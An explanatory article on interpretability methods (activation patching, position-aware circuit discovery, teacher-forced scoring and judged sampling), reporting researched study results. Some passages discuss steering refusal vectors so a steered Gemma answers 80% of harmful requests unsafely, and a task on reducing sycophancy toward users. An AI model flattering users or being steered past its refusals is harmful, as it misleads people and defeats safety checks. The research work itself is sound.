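An error of a few positions can matter even within the fixed tokens of a chat format. In the experiment on rewards, four of these tokens are between the user's message and the model's reply. Activations from choices of the earlier and the later reward overlapped heavily at the first token but were cleanly separated by the last.

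### How effects cancel across positions

Choosing positions carefully is harder when an automatic method searches for a whole circuit. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that these methods usually give each connection, or edge, one score for the entire prompt. An edge runs from the output of one component to the input of another. GPT-2 small has about 10,000 edges even when positions are ignored, so patching each one separately takes a long time. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

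effect of edge ≈ (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient

The activations are the sending component's outputs, and the gradient measures how much the score changes when the receiving component's input changes slightly. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

Adding these estimates across positions can hide an important edge, because positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose edge A has an effect of +100 at one position and −95 at another, while edge B has an effect of 10 at each of three positions. The totals are 5 for A and 30 for B, so B ranks higher. Summing absolute values instead gives 195 for A and 30 for B, which ranks A higher.

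Absolute values do not solve a related problem, which Haklay and colleagues call overestimation. An edge with an effect of 25 at a single position would still rank below B, because B's three small effects add up to 30. If the circuit can include only one of the two edges, the method chooses B, even though B's largest effect at any single position is smaller.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems by ranking the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in several ways. For cancellation, they ranked edges once by total absolute effect and once by a total in which positive and negative effects at different positions could cancel. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, and the top 1% differed by only 3.9%.

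The test for overestimation compared each edge's total absolute effect across positions with its largest absolute effect at any one position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control. How positions are combined therefore matters more than which data sample is used, though more than four fifths of the top edges stay the same. The comparison does not show which ranking is right.

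Haklay and colleagues instead score every edge separately at each position. They also add edges between positions, because an attention head at one token reads from earlier tokens. For each pair of positions, they estimate how the head's output would change if only its query, key or value changed. The query and key determine how much attention a token receives, and the value is the information the head takes from it. These additions make the graph much larger, with an average of about 593,000 edges for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

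### Combining tokens into spans

Scores for each position can be averaged over a dataset only if that position has the same meaning in every prompt. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues introduce a span schema, which divides each prompt into labelled stretches of tokens. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both belong to the span "subject".

The schema defines a smaller graph with one position per span. Let e be an edge in this graph that runs from component u in span s to component v in span r. For a prompt x, the corresponding token-level edges are

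f(x, e) = {edges from u at token i to v at token j, with i in s and j in r}

The score of e is the sum of their scores, averaged over the dataset D:

score(e) = (1 / |D|) · Σ over x in D [ Σ over e′ in f(x, e) of g(x, e′) ]

Here g(x, e′) is the estimated effect of one token-level edge. If an edge scores 3 at "Black" and 5 at "Plague", its score for that prompt is 8. If the same edge scores 6 at "war" in the other prompt, its average across the two prompts is 7. After choosing a circuit in the smaller graph, the method converts it back to a token-level circuit for each prompt by including every corresponding edge.

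The formula still adds positive and negative effects within a span, so +100 and −95 total 5, and many small effects can accumulate in a long span. The benefit of a schema therefore depends on whether its boundaries separate tokens with different roles.

A schema also doesn't specify which activation to copy when corresponding spans have different lengths. The token-level effects in the formula require a replacement activation for every token, and the label "subject" alone doesn't determine whether the replacement for "war" should come from "Black" or "Plague". Patching between such prompts requires a further rule, such as pairing the last token of each span.

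### Generating a schema automatically

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model. Haklay and colleagues automated this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude received three groups of five example prompts, generated a schema for each group and merged the three into one. They accepted the merged schema if it could be validly applied to at least 80% of the 15 examples, and otherwise repeated the process.

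A valid application puts every token in exactly one span and keeps the spans in the prescribed order, but its labels may still not make sense. Haklay and colleagues required at least 90% of applications across the whole dataset to be valid and discarded the rest. They checked the labels separately against human judgement, and agreement ranged from 81.5% to 100%. The process was not always stable, and in one run on the indirect-object task only 48.1% of applications were valid.

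They also tested schemas that take the target model's computation into account. They computed a saliency score for each token from the token's input vector and the gradient of the metric:

s(t) = ‖e(t) · ∇M(t)‖

Here e(t) is the input vector of token t, and ∇M(t) is the gradient of the metric with respect to that vector. They converted the scores to shares with a softmax and marked a token as important if its share exceeded 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. Claude saw these marks, called a mask, and had to give a token role its own span if it was marked as important in many prompts. Because the mask depends on the metric, a metric that tracks the wrong feature could also misplace the span boundaries.

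### Results with position-aware circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to evaluate them. They measured how often a circuit's most probable next token matched the full model's. Circuits that specify positions reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore them. Some of this advantage comes from how they counted edges, because a circuit that ignores positions must include each of its edges at every position.

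- In the task of completing a year, which they ran on GPT-2 small, the mask led Claude to separate the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. A human-designed schema does the same. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span, and small circuits matched the model less well.
- In the indirect-object task, automatic schemas did about as well as human ones in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3-8B they did slightly better in the main experiment, but there was no clear difference across repeated trials.
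- In Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes, Llama-3-8B had to identify the person to whom a pronoun refers. The mask again improved the automatic schemas and made their results comparable to those of a human-designed one.

The year task was unusable on Llama-3-8B because the model's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit. The prompts end after the first two digits of a year, partway through the three-digit token, and the model's accuracy was 0%. A schema cannot correct for this mismatch between the prompts and the tokenizer.

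The method also requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt. In the indirect-object task, the indirect object is the first name in some prompts and the second in others, so Haklay and colleagues treated the two orders as separate datasets. Putting both names in one span would allow a single schema but mix their effects. A study of sycophancy would likewise need separate schemas for opinions placed before and after the question.

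Later work does not routinely use span schemas. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searches for circuits without distinguishing positions, then recalculates the edge scores for each position as a check. In its five models, 64% to 74% of the total attribution was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Ignoring positions may do less harm when effects are this concentrated, but the paper notes that positive and negative scores can cancel. It leaves position-aware circuit discovery for future work.

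### Learning which tokens to pair

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network to choose the positions. The network receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the activations from two prompts. For the prompts "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris". It also selects which part of the activation to replace, so that the patch changes Vienna's country to France without changing other attributes.

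The network gives every pair of tokens a score from 0 to 1, with an extra option to leave a token unpatched. A patch can mix activations from several tokens during training, but each token can have at most one partner during testing.

Sun and colleagues evaluated HyperDAS on Llama-3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark which scores a patch on whether it changes the intended attribute and preserves the others. With a separate network for each kind of entity, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 out of 100, compared with 76.0 for an earlier method that always patches the last token of the entity's name.

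The higher score does not prove that HyperDAS finds the positions the model normally uses. For city names with three tokens, HyperDAS usually copied an activation from the last token of one name to the second-to-last token of the other. In deep layers, it often inserted the information at punctuation marks. These positions may work well for changing the answer without having the same role in both prompts.

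Sun and colleagues also trained a version that had to treat the two prompts alike. It averaged 76.9, almost the same as the fixed-position method, but scored much higher for cities (83.9 against 66.9) and much lower for verbs (62.6 against 77.0).

Training HyperDAS on one attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the data as training the earlier method. HyperDAS also needs a known correct outcome for each patch, which for refusal researchers would have to supply as text or as a token metric. With a metric based on "I", HyperDAS would learn to pair whichever tokens raise that metric, whether or not the model then refuses.

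### Why a null result at one position is not enough

Even a correctly aligned patch can miss information that the model uses elsewhere. Ma and Rui's experiment on couplets shows how much the result depends on the position chosen. They patched activations from a prompt whose first line ended in one word, such as "fear", into one whose first line ended in another, such as "fright". They then counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the word from the first prompt, using five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each.

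At the best layer, patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme in 54% of completions for the 8B Qwen3 model, 73% for the 14B model and 74% for the 32B model. Patching the line break had no clear effect in any of the three models. Ma and Rui also patched all layers at once, in case they had missed the right one.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
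|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching Qwen3-32B at the rhyme word shows that activations in the prompt determine the rhyme. Someone who had patched only the line break might have concluded that they don't. A probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but the model did not appear to use that information.

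Only Gemma-3-27B showed a clear effect at the line break, though the 95% intervals are wide because there were only five pairs of prompts. The effect of its rhyme word is strong in early layers and drops sharply around layer 30, just as the effect of the line break rises. At layer 33, patching the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads appear to move most of the information from the word to the line break. A patch at either position can therefore give a null result if the researcher chooses the wrong layer.

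Information can also be spread over several positions, so that no small patch restores the behaviour. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, the learned prefix changed Gemma's judgements of whether syllogisms were valid. In 24 cases where the prefix often changed the judgement, copying activations from the unprefixed run had the following effects.

| Patched tokens | Share of the score change removed |
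|---|---|
| Final token before the answer | 0.012 |
| Tokens of the syllogism | about 0 |
| All tokens after the prefix | 0.786 |

Neither narrow patch would have shown that activations at this layer could reverse most of the change. The broad patch also covers the instructions and the explanation of the answer labels, so the cause may lie there or in a combination of tokens. Researchers can try a broad patch like this before they interpret a null result. If it restores the score, the information is in the patched positions, and they can patch smaller groups of those positions to find it. If it does not, the model may still be using information from the unpatched prefix, or the relevant computation may happen at another layer.

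## How can a behaviour that takes many tokens be scored?

A score taken at the end of the prompt cannot measure a difference that appears later, such as whether the reply is in verse. Researchers can instead supply a full answer and calculate the probability that the model gives it, which takes less computation than generating full replies.

### Scoring an answer the model did not write

In teacher forcing, the researcher appends a chosen answer to the prompt and records the probability that the model gives each of its tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. For an answer a with tokens a(1) to a(T), the score is the sum of the log-probabilities:

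S(a) = Σ log p(a(t) | prompt, a(1), …, a(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T

Because the whole answer is known in advance, the model can process it in one run. The sum of its tokens' log-probabilities is the logarithm of the probability that a sampled reply starts with exactly this text. To score a complete reply, the answer must include the token that ends the reply. Otherwise the score for "5" also counts replies that continue to "50".

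Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) used this score in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* to study how two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-8B, read a number off a bar chart. They patched between pairs of charts that differ in one respect, such as the height of one bar. If the right answers for a pair are 20 and 25 and the model splits numbers into digits, both answers start with "2", so a first-token score cannot distinguish them.

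Niu and colleagues therefore computed a margin between the two full answers, where a(o) is the right answer for the original chart and a(c) the right answer for the altered one:

M = S(a(o)) − S(a(c))

The normalised recovery has the same form as for a logit difference:

R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered)

If the answers start with the same tokens, those tokens cancel in the margin. When Niu and colleagues patched the image tokens around the changed top of the bar, R was 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, although the body covers more tokens.

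The margin between two answers does not show whether a third scores higher than both. In another experiment, Niu and colleagues took the bar's height from one chart and the scale of its axis from another, which made four answers plausible, and they scored all four. In Qwen, R was 0.80, and the answer that combined the new height with the new scale scored higher than the other three in 91% of cases.

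### Why length matters

These chart answers are short numbers, but a refusal may take one sentence and a helpful answer several paragraphs. Each extra token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities, because no log-probability is above zero. In this invented example, the sum is higher for a short refusal, although the model gives each token of the helpful answer a higher probability.

| | Refusal, 4 tokens | Helpful answer, 20 tokens | Refusal minus helpful answer |
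|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token | 30% | 70% | |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −4.8 | −7.1 | 2.3 |
| Mean log-probability per token | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The sum shows which of these two exact texts the model is more likely to write. But a long reply can be worded in more ways than a short one, so each wording tends to be less probable, even if the model usually helps. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length but also shrinks the effect of decisive words. If a patch lowers the log-probability of "cannot" by 4, the sum falls by 4 in a refusal of any length, but the mean falls by 1 in a 4-token refusal and by 0.2 in a 20-token one.

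A constant preference for the shorter answer does little harm in patching, since it is present both before and after the patch. But a patch that makes every token less probable can distort the difference between the summed log-probabilities. Suppose it lowers each log-probability in the example by 0.2. The refusal's sum falls by 0.8 and the helpful answer's by 4.0, so the margin moves 3.2 towards refusal, although the patch has only done general damage. The difference between the mean log-probabilities does not change.

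### Preferred and rejected answers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used a sum without a correction for length to ask where training on human preferences changes a model. The study patches between two models rather than two prompts: Llama-3.2-1B, which only continues text, and its instruction-tuned version. The answers come from 80 pairs in an Anthropic dataset in which people marked one reply as preferred and the other as rejected. For each prompt x, the score is

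Δ log p = log p(preferred | x) − log p(rejected | x)

The base and tuned models processed the same text with the same tokenizer, so their token positions matched exactly. Chaudhury patched one layer's activations from the tuned model into the base model and found that patching the middle layers raised the score most. A regression that predicted the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations kept only layer 8 of the 16. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised there. However, the coefficient for layer 8 was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models was associated with a smaller gain in score.

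The size of the effects is also a reason for caution. Patching layer 9 changed the score by about 160 on average, which must have built up over many tokens. When the two replies differ in length, part of such a change could come from a general shift in token probabilities. Comparing pairs whose preferred reply is shorter with pairs whose preferred reply is longer would help estimate the size of that part.

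The paper describes the tuned model's training as preference optimisation in one place and supervised fine-tuning in another, so it is also unclear what caused the difference between the models. The study covers only one pair of models, and its score shows which of two existing replies the patched model favours, not what it would write.

### Generative causal mediation

In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities of long replies to choose where to steer a model, then tested the choice in generated text. Their method starts with two prompts that lead to different behaviour and the model's reply to each.

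1. Run the model on the original prompt and score the long replies by teacher forcing.
2. Repeat the run with the output of one attention head replaced by its value from the contrasting prompt.
3. Rank the heads by how far the replacement moves the score towards the contrasting reply, and steer only the top few per cent.

The change in step 3 is the head's indirect effect, meaning the part of the prompt's influence that passes through that head:

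indirect effect of head h = m(original prompt, h from the contrasting prompt) − m(original prompt)

Here m is the score computed from the log-probabilities of the long replies. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried two alternatives to exact patching. Attribution patching estimates the effect from gradients, and knockouts disable heads. They built 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Original reply | Contrasting reply |
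|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing refusal | One token, which varies from pair to pair | Helpful answer | Refusal |
| Reducing sycophancy | The user loves or hates a haiku and asks for a critique | Praise | Criticism |
| Changing style | The system prompt asks for prose or verse | Prose | Verse |

All the replies were 128 tokens long, so neither reply in a pair had the advantage of being shorter. The models came from three families: Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-13B-DPO and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct.

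To check the selected heads, the researchers steered them and had the models write replies. A judge model rated each reply for the intended behaviour, fluency and relevance, and a reply counted as a success only if it got the top rating on all three. The judge agreed with a human on 82% to 95% of ratings, depending on what it was judging. The table shows success rates averaged over the tasks, models, three steering methods and 120 combinations of steering strength and share of heads.

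| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Linear probes | 34% |
| At random | 27% |
| Knockouts | 26% |

These averages include settings that barely affect the model and settings that break it. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task and model except refusal in SOLAR. Activation patching did not beat probes in every case. With one steering method, steering the heads chosen by probes turned Qwen's prose into verse 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the heads chosen by activation patching.

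Sankaranarayanan and colleagues show that a score over a long reply can find heads that control what the model writes. None of their comparison methods ranked heads by a single-token score, so the results do not show that the long reply was necessary. A single-token score might select the same heads.

The sycophancy task is also weaker evidence than its success rate suggests. Criticising a haiku for a user who hates it is just as agreeable as praising it for a user who loves it, so the two prompts differ in the user's opinion but not in whether the model defers to it. A patch may transfer little more than a negative tone. The task was easy enough that steering a random 3% of Qwen's heads could reach a 100% success rate. On other datasets, the success rate was only 10% to 30% for sycophancy, compared with 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.

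### Patching at every token of a steered reply

A long answer can also be treated as a series of single-token choices. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this to find out how a refusal vector takes effect inside Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They compared a steered and an unsteered run on the same text, rather than runs on two different prompts, so every position in one run had an exact counterpart in the other.

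They let the steered model write a reply by greedy decoding. Then they fed this reply to both versions of the model and compared the two versions' top predictions at each token position.

| Reply so far | Steered model's top token | Unsteered model's top token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | I | Here | z(I) − z(Here) |
| I | cannot | can | z(cannot) − z(can) |
| I cannot | provide | provide | skipped |

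The score at each position is the logit difference between the two top tokens, leaving out positions where they agree. Cheng and colleagues then used a gradient method to estimate how much each edge contributes to the score, and averaged the estimates over positions and replies. They repeated the procedure with replies written by the unsteered model, using both harmful and harmless requests.

With this design, the researcher doesn't have to guess the target tokens, and averaging over positions stops the score from growing with length. But it counts every disagreement, including ones unrelated to refusal. A position where the steered model would write "dangerous" and the unsteered one "harmful" contributes as much to the map as a position where the choice is between "cannot" and "can".

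Long replies may also dominate the average. For Llama and its main steering vector, the compliant replies contain 14,351 tokens and the refusals 1,643. If each position counts equally, compliant replies carry about 90% of the weight, before any positions are skipped. A related result suggests that the most informative tokens may be near the start. When Cheng and colleagues trained steering vectors on example replies, using only the first 64 tokens worked much better than using all 512.

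The circuits are fairly small. The table shows how many edges were needed to recover 85% of the steering effect on the token scores.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Edges considered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8% |

The edges outside the circuit recovered almost nothing. In Gemma and Llama, the circuits for vectors trained in three different ways overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found for one vector also recovered most of the effect of another.

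Most of the strongest edges led to the values, which determine what information attention heads carry, to the MLPs or to the final output. Very few led to the queries and keys, which determine which tokens the heads attend to. Cheng and colleagues tested this pattern in generated text by giving the steered model the unsteered model's attention weights at every step. Steering lost 8.8% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they replaced the values instead. For example, the steered Gemma model gave unsafe replies to 80% of harmful requests. That figure fell to 74% with the unsteered model's attention weights and to 6% with its values.

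The finding about attention therefore holds for text the models wrote themselves. The 85% figure for the circuits is a score on supplied text, so it does not measure how often a model steered only through those edges would refuse.

### One wording among many

A supplied answer is only one way to express a behaviour. The probability that a model refuses is the sum of the probabilities of all possible refusals:

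P(refusal) = Σ p(r), summed over all replies r that refuse

Teacher forcing measures one term of this sum, and for a long reply that term is tiny. If each of 128 tokens has a probability of 70%, the whole reply has a probability of 0.7^128, or about 1.5 × 10^−20. A patch that only changes the model's preferred wording could make this exact refusal a thousand times less likely without affecting how often the model refuses. Subtracting the score of a supplied helpful answer does not solve the problem, because the difference still falls if the helpful answer's probability stays the same.

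As with first tokens, adding up the probabilities of several wordings helps. Researchers can choose the wordings by sampling refusals from both the patched and the unpatched model, since a list based only on the unpatched model may miss the patched model's new phrasing.

A supplied answer also conditions the model on text that it might not have written. Once the text contains "I'm sorry, but I", most continuations are refusals, so the scores on the later tokens measure how readily the model continues a refusal rather than whether it would start one. Reporting separate scores for the opening and the rest of the answer would distinguish the two.

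### Sampling replies and having them judged

The direct alternative is to let the patched model write many replies and count how many show the behaviour. This captures the behaviour however it is worded, but it has its own drawbacks.

If the true refusal rate is p, the rate measured in n independent replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 replies and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 7 points. Detecting a real change from 50% to 45% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,570 replies per condition. At 300 tokens each, generating these replies for a single patch takes about 470,000 runs of the model. Scoring two supplied answers on 100 prompts takes 200 runs, though each run processes a longer text. Sampling more replies to the same prompts reduces the noise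 for those prompts but gives little information about other prompts.

Greedy decoding, which both Sankaranarayanan et al. and Cheng et al. used, avoids sampling noise because it always gives the same reply. But it can hide changes that users would notice. For example, a patch that raises the probability of refusing a request from 10% to 40% may not change the greedy reply.

The judge adds errors that more samples cannot remove. If it recognises a share s of real refusals and wrongly flags a share f of other replies, then

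measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

With s = 0.87 and f = 0.13, a fall in the true rate from 90% to 50% is measured as a fall from 80% to 50%. Researchers who know s and f from human labels can correct for this with p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f), if the patch does not change the error rates. The patch may well change them, because strongly patched models can produce text unlike anything in the labelled sample.

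In the refusal experiments by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, two ways of scoring the same replies gave very different results. When they steered all of Qwen's heads at the highest strength, a search for typical refusal phrases counted 100% of the replies as successes, but the judge accepted none. The judge also required replies to be fluent and relevant, and these probably failed that requirement despite containing refusal phrases. When they steered half of the heads, chosen by activation patching, at the same strength, the phrase search found no refusals and the judge accepted 22% of the replies.

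### Token scores for a first search

Using a judge to score generated text is impractical when searching a whole model. Testing each of the 195,865 edges in Qwen3 8B on 100 prompts, with one 300-token reply each, would take almost 6 billion runs. A token score makes the search feasible because it changes smoothly with the model's activations, so a gradient can estimate the effects of all edges at once. A judge's verdict has no such gradient. An earlier version of the mediation work, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, also notes that judgements give only coarse feedback on an intervention. A token score can still change when an effect is too small to alter any verdict.

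The later mediation results support searching this way, because heads chosen by the gradient estimate steered generated text as well as heads chosen by exact patching, on average. Assessing the choices still took 810,000 generated replies, because the researchers tested every combination of settings.

Which token score to use depends on where the answers diverge. A logit difference at one position is enough when the choice always falls at a known token, such as a bracket that opens a citation. Scoring full answers is better when the candidates start the same way, as 20 and 25 do, or when the behaviour is spread over the whole reply, as verse is. Either way, the components the search selects still need to be tested in generated text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates steered models with a single-token score in one test and a judge's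 rating of generated text in the other.

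## If a patch restores the score, has the cause of the behaviour been found?

A patch that restores the score shows that an activation can change the answer, provided that the token metric tracks the behaviour, the patched positions play the same role in both prompts, and the patch did not restore the score merely by damaging the model. But other activations might change the answer too, the patch might work on only some of the prompts, or the model might never use this activation to produce the answer on ordinary text.

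### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, although the corrupted activation comes from another prompt, not from random noise. They stress that neither result implies the other, and use two hypothetical circuits to show why.

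In both circuits, components A and B feed into a component C, and only C affects the output directly. In the AND circuit, C produces the right answer only if A and B both have their clean activations. In the OR circuit, either one is enough.

| Activation of A | Activation of B | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Right | Right |
| Clean | Corrupted | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Clean | Wrong | Right |
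| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |

Patching a clean A into the corrupted run moves the model from the last line of the table to the second. This restores the answer in the OR circuit but not in the AND circuit, where A appears not to matter. Patching a corrupted A into the clean run moves the model from the first line to the third. This breaks the AND circuit but not the OR circuit. The same holds for B, so each direction of patching misses both components in one of the circuits. Patching A and B together would reveal their effect, but the researcher would first have to suspect that pair.

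Heimersheim and Nanda also imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, a single unit of an MLP, combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, patching corrupted activations into the clean run identifies the input vectors of both words, the head and the neuron. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation restores the answer because the model computed it in the clean run, after the head had copied "Nobel".

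Sufficiency is easy to demonstrate in late layers. For example, patching the entire residual stream at the last position after the final layer always gives a recovery of 1, but doesn't show how the model found the answer.

Something like the OR circuit occurs in real models. In GPT-2 small, backup heads start to copy the right name when a researcher disables one of the heads that normally copy it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier estimate that backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that adds 3 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.9, because backups would supply the other 2.1. A weaker head without a backup could then rank above it.

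### Interactions between components

The gap between the two directions can be measured. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes by which it acts. Here the cause is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the effect is the rise in the score. Researchers use the natural indirect effect (NIE) to estimate how much of that rise passes through one component.

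Let Y(p, q) be the score when the model runs on prompt p with the component's activation taken from prompt q. The two directions of patching measure

NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The NIE is the drop in the score after patching into the clean run. The PIE, or pure indirect effect, is the rise after patching into the corrupted run. (Some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the second quantity.) The difference between them is the interaction:

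INT = NIE − PIE

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, component A in the AND circuit has an NIE of 1 and a PIE of 0, so its interaction is 1. In the OR circuit, its NIE is 0 and its PIE is 1, so its interaction is −1.

Interactions enter the NIE because a patch replaces only one component's output, while the residual stream carries other information around that component, and later layers respond to both together. If those layers only added the two contributions, the component would have the same effect in both runs and the interaction would be zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction's size depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how nonlinear the later computation is. That computation includes the score, so a nonlinear score such as probability can itself add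 an interaction.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using the logit difference on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names.

| Heads | Rank by NIE | Rank by PIE |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9, which copies the right name | 12 | 1 |
| Four backup heads | 15 to 128 | 4 to 12 |
| Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name | 2 to 26 | 19 to 139 |

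Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The nine heads that detect repetition show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run has almost no effect, because that prompt has no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to act on. Keeping only the top 26 heads by PIE, as many as the published circuit contains, would exclude eight of the nine.

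How much the rankings disagree depends on the prompts. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.996 for a task in which the corrupted prompt only changed a word from singular to plural. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

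Using similar prompts does not solve the problem, however. Head 5.5 ranked second by NIE with unrelated names but dropped out of the top 26 with swapped names. When the names were swapped, both prompts contained a repeated name, so the experiment could no longer trace how the model detects one.

The effects of single heads also do not predict the effect of a group. Replacing the 26 circuit heads with their corrupted activations lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, far less than the sum of the two effects, 6.19. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

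Vaidvanathan and colleagues propose reporting the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A large value indicates that a component's apparent importance depends on the state of the rest of the model. Measuring it for one component requires only patching in both directions, but testing every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million patched runs per prompt.

The sign of the interaction is harder to interpret. A negative value suggests redundancy, but three of the four backup heads in the table had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were working. Head 10.2 did behave like a backup even though its interaction was close to zero, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were disabled. This difference between the heads showed up only when they were patched together.

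### A direction the model does not normally use

Researchers looking for a single feature, such as whether the indirect object is the first or the second name, often patch only one direction within a component's activation. If v is a direction of length 1, h the activation to change and h′ the activation to copy from, then

patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Patching along a direction v changes only the activation's component along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the answer through a normally dormant pathway.

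Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The signal passes through the third unit. The first is disconnected because its weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third unit.

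1. The activation to change is (1, 0, 1), and the activation to copy from is (5, 0, 5).
2. Their projections on v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2) v = (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is what the network would produce for an input of 5, although the third unit still has the value 1. Completely replacing the first two units would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1. The patch along v changes the output because the disconnected unit differs between the inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the dormant unit. No ordinary input could produce the patched state.

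An MLP in GPT-2 small can contain many such directions. It maps its 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, which are added to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the hidden layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes the position of the indirect object. The method trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They trained one direction in the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names and sentence templates.

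The first measure of success is the share of the logit difference that a patch removes. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit. The second measure is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

| Patched activation | Logit difference removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
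| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part is the part that the three main name-copying heads do not use to direct their attention.)

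The MLP direction behaves like the one in the small network. Patching along it removed almost half of the logit difference, while replacing the whole hidden layer slightly increased the difference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the patch's effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

Makelov and colleagues still found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch in an MLP need not reflect anything the MLP has learned. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, and recommend searching the residual stream instead.

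### Is it an illusion?

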